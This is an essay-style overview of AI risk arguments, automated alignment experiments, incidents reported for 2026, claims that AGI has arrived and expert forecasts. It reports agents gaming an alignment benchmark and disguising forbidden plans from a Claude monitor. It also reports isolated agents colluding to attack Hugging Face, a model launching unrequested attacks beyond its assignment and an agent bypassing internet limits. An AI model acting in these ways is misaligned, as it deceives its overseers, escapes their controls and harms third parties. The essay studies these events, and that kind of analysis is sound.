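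Developers might get warnings on the way. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* argues that a system with a 10% chance of a successful takeover might try anyway if it expected more powerful AIs to come later. People would then probably see a failed attempt first. The same passage rightly adds that a system with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation. But developers who had watched several failed attempts would know much more about that situation than Yudkowsky and Soares's two stages suggest.

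*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argues that success with today's products has given safety researchers a false sense of security. Product developers can run an experiment and look at the result, but the essay argues that for superintelligence, people need enough theory before they run some of the experiments. Evidence from today's systems is still useful, especially about the next system, which will resemble them, but it becomes less useful with each later generation.

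The last argument is that a mistake might be permanent. Engineers made aeroplanes safer because people survived to investigate crashes and improve later designs. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, writes that a failed trial of superintelligence could kill everyone. If each new generation of AI brought a 2% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of avoiding one through 20 generations would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Aguirre concludes that such a momentous and irreversible decision belongs to humanity as a whole, not to a few companies and countries in a race.

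Irreversibility raises the stakes of a disaster without making one more likely, and how much weight it deserves depends on the earlier arguments. People can correct most mistakes, however painfully, if no system can gain a decisive advantage. But if a system can gain one, even a small chance of error justifies much more caution than people normally apply to new technology.

### Can AI do the safety research?

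If people can't supervise superhuman systems, perhaps other AI systems can help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested part of this idea by having Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, one at a time. The behaviours included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their false beliefs, and seeking power. Teams of five Claude agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

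Several rules made cheating harder. The agents never saw the test questions, and they couldn't train the small model on answers from a more capable one. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the progress on three to five tests, which one poor result lowers more than it would an ordinary average. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the distance to a perfect result on three tests, its ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is only 40%.

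Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents made progress on all ten behaviours, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The improvements also showed up on a test the agents hadn't known about, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. Their proposals covered seven of the behaviours, and Claude's best method beat the best human one on each of the seven. Claude took about six hours on average to reach that point.

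Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had one attempt each and saw no results, while Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which benefited from luck. Anthropic reports that on deception Claude closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20% on average, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The difference in cost is harder to dispute, since each agent cost about $4 an hour and each person $150.

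In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to make an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 safer. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a weaker AI can make its successor safer. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already received some safety training. Sonnet 5's result is also probably inflated, because it was trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit that produced the final figures.

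In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain why such results might not extend to superintelligence. They examine a plan to have each generation of AI help show that the next one is safe. They argue that even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research, it could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

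Their main reason is that someone has to judge from test results how a system would behave in situations nobody can test. People are bad at such judgements, so an AI trained on human approval will make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. In physics, experiments eventually expose errors like this, as they did with the belief that light travels through an invisible "aether". But an error in a safety assessment might become apparent only after the developer has released a dangerous system.

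Evidence can also be less independent than it seems. If ten independent tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes every test miss it, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one AI share the same training, so research by many copies is especially likely to have shared flaws.

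The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a small example of this risk. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In about two thirds of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in case it scored higher by chance. In others, it imitated the test's format in the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. But the monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cases because the model still tends to mention cheating in its written reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

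AI can therefore already speed up safety research where a good test exists. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not apply to failures that are rare, new or hard to measure. These are the failures people worry about most with superintelligence.

### Harm before human level

Some critics think attention to superintelligence distracts from the damage AI is already doing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the real harms come from companies that exploit workers, take people's data and concentrate power. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no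 less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured only public opinion, and legislators and funders may behave differently because their time and money are limited.

The incidents of 2026 make it harder to separate present harm from future harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI says it did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

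At that time, the best system on the Remote Labor Index could complete about 16% of freelance projects to a client's standard. Systems that were far from replacing a remote worker could still break into a real company. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

These events support the view that particular abilities matter more than general human level. They also make it more plausible that many copies might cooperate without permission, as Karnofsky assumes, although the agents had a much smaller goal than overthrowing humanity. They are weaker evidence for the arguments about superintelligence, because the agents gained no lasting power and people discovered and contained what had happened.

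A later test offers more direct evidence on whether danger rises with ability. The Next Web reported in September that the AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures count only completed attacks, so Astra may have been more willing to attack or just more likely to succeed when it tried, though the difference would matter little to the victims of a real attack.

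AI companies' safety rules also deal with abilities one at a time. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has separate levels for hacking and for other dangerous skills, and a model that reaches a level must have stricter safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in hacking, as a precaution. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at "Critical", the highest level. Anthropic said in June that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

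Such thresholds let a company respond to a dangerous skill without deciding whether its model is an AGI. They work only for dangers that someone has listed and can measure, and they don't necessarily stop development. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

### Who wanted to slow down

Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence want to prohibit systems far beyond human level because they think nobody knows how to control them. Aguirre adds that the decision to build such systems would be irreversible, and he proposes legal limits on the compute used to train and run AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV.

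The heads of the largest companies asked for less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", which is closest to the argument that systems may improve faster than people can learn to supervise them. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating how fast the companies advance, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

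Later that month, OpenAI paused training and other work that lets its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In either case, OpenAI stopped because of what its existing systems had done. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

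## Claims that human level has arrived, and forecasts that disagree, late 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters as possibly the first AGI on 3 September, three weeks before the company paused work on its most capable models. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He didn't say which definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and guessed that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold", which is mainly a prediction about how people will use the term.

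OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but the company did not formally claim in its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra to have built it, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. Such a claim would have been hard to defend, since in November Astra still failed about four in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

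On 6 September Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". His post, which appears in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that trained Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next, but not what he means by AGI. He has used at least two meanings before:

- Fox Business reports that he and Nvidia have defined AGI as AI that passes professional exams in many fields with top scores. Language models have done well on exams of this kind since GPT-4 in 2023, so on this definition AGI hardly had to wait for Astra.
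- In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang replied "I think we've achieved AGI", but added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value for ever, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody has yet shown an AI building such a company.

Musser recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

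### 62.7% or 99.9%

The best evidence for Brockman's claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed the test to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and the foundation judges an AI's efficiency on each level against the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

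ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups, at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Common set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns show the same model with different memory set-ups. In the common set-up, Astra loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it wrote. In the other, it keeps its reasoning from move to move, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long.

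OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game again on every move, and lost the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

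Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, and that rival developers can't use OpenAI's set-up. But neither setting is specific to puzzle games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly. The 99.9% score is therefore more informative about what Astra can do when it works as its developer intended. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also manage in the common set-up, where deciding what to write down is part of the problem, and only that set-up gives a fair comparison between companies.

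Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the common set-up. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake. The proper comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, and the improvement is still huge.

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person does. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% even with a poor memory, which suggests that it beats the average player, though the comparison is rough because its score comes from a different, partly private set. With a good memory, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and it acknowledges that this was wrong.

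Astra also invented a shorthand for the objects and rules in each game and used it to plan its moves. These notes are evidence against LeCun's doubts about world models and Marcus's doubts about symbolic reasoning, at least for small worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because real life is far more complicated and open-ended than these games.

### Tests that Astra hasn't taken

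Within hours of Huang's post, Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn up ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions three of them: writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence. That objection is reasonable for the screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could write. The video game is a fairer test, and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that Astra may not be far from passing it, although most video games are much more complex.

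Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, since Brockman says that OpenAI's models struggle with some very basic tasks. But Walsh is asking whether Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities, which broadly human-level AI need not do. His objection to ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on Brockman's claim. He says the test measures how well a system adapts to something new, which is only one part of intelligence.

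An employer might care more about whether a system keeps learning after its first day. Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares today's AI to a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its network or in a file of notes, as long as it behaves like something that learns. He has been surprised by how well notes alone can work. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support him, because it learned each game without any change to its network. But a game is far shorter than a job, and over months of work the notes could become too long or muddled to help.

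The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. The society, which has its own research conference and journal, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and says that no generally accepted test exists. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Some of the other tests need a robot, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

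The society also warns against crediting Astra with OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The distinction matters for claims about Astra, but it matters less for whether AI has reached human level, because a developer can use both systems together.

### What the forecasters were asked

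If researchers can't agree on whether AGI has arrived, the results of a survey on when it will arrive depend heavily on how the question describes AGI. For this reason, Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided the phrase "human level" in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked 549 people when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. Two of the four groups they surveyed had attended conferences organised by Müller, Bostrom or both. The other two were members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

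The most recent large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its standard for AGI is much higher than matching a typical worker, and it counts AGI as having arrived only once most of the panel agree that it has.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Conditions | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | No major disruption to science; "never" answers left out | 2040 overall, 2040 to 2050 by group |
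| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a chat test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learns an old Atari game | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder chat test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car | None | October 2032 |
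| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | An AI on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Most of the panel agree that it exists, before 2100 | 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |

The institute's 2050 does not mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by that year. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree on AGI before 2100, and names 2050 as the middle date *if* that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

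$$0.8\times 0.5=0.4.$$

The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the 50% date around 2057. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people. The other 20% covers every way the panel might not agree by 2100. AGI may be impossible or take longer, governments may stop it, or it may exist while the experts still disagree about its definition.

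### Wording or pace?

The dates in the table span 88 years, but 69 of those years separate the answers to two questions in the same AI Impacts survey. That gap is hard to justify, because every occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task could do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later date also requires economic deployment, but the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. The gap looks more like an effect of wording. Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same definition in a different way can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

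Without the 2116 figure, the range shrinks to 22 years, from 2028 to 2050. Different definitions also explain part of this remaining range. On Metaculus, adding the model car and the harder tests to the definition moves the forecast date four years later. In a 2009 poll that Müller and Bostrom cite, researchers at an AGI conference expected a machine to pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, to pass the Turing test by 2040 and to do Nobel-level research by 2045.

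Disagreement about pace is easier to see when everyone answers the same question. The institute asked when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's measure. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. During the survey, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. Getting from there to eight hours takes

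$$\log_2\frac{480}{186}\approx 1.4$$

doublings. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, estimated in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in about six months, before the end of 2026. If it takes until the middle of 2030, each doubling takes about three years. So the median expert expects either a drastic slowdown or a long delay before it starts, and no difference in definitions can explain that.

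Forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the panel's earlier forecasts and found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. On the AGI question, the dates by which the median expert gives a 25% and a 75% chance of AGI are 26 years apart, while the median dates for experts and superforecasters differ by only three years.

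### How good are these forecasts?

The experts have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. They predicted that the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, but Mythos had almost reached that by May. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one within about a year, although mathematicians still have to check it.

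Forecasters have accordingly moved their dates earlier. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five by 2025, even on questions that involve robots.

However, Müller and Bostrom warn that predictions about AI tend to be for "in 25 years or so", whenever people make them. Their own overall median was 27 or 28 years ahead, AI Impacts' in 2023 was 24, and the institute's is 24 again, though the 2022 survey's was 38. Forecasters who keep giving dates about 25 years away may be expressing a general feeling that AGI is neither close nor very far off, more than a calculation. The prediction markets and the models based on computing power don't follow this pattern, and both give earlier dates than the expert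 surveys.

Financial markets provide another kind of forecast. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add roughly a point to real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only some of that to spending on AI. He also cites a finding by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. The models may have disappointed investors, as he suggests, or frightened some people into buying safe government bonds. Either way, this is evidence about transformative AI, because AI could match professionals at desk work for years before growth reached 10%.

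### Forecasts for superintelligence

Few researchers have surveyed experts about what happens after human level. Müller and Bostrom asked experts to suppose that a human-level machine existed and estimate how likely machines were to then greatly surpass every person in most professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty, so most of these experts didn't treat human level as a ceiling. For thirty years, people from the AGI conferences gave 90%, while the hundred most-cited researchers, only 29 of whom replied, gave 50%.

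The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts a vaguer question, how important AI will have become by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity, 24% as much as agriculture, and 11% as much as the rise of humans. Murphy and colleagues observe that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence.

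Some of those heads say an even bigger change has begun. The Week reports that Elon Musk and then Altman declared in the summer of 2026 that the singularity had arrived, meaning that people can no longer keep up with how fast AI improves itself. Marcus replied that nobody making the claim had defined it and that people could still switch the systems off. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is evidence that progress has sped up, but METR's staff could still study the change by interviewing the people in charge. Huang, who says that AGI is already here, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".
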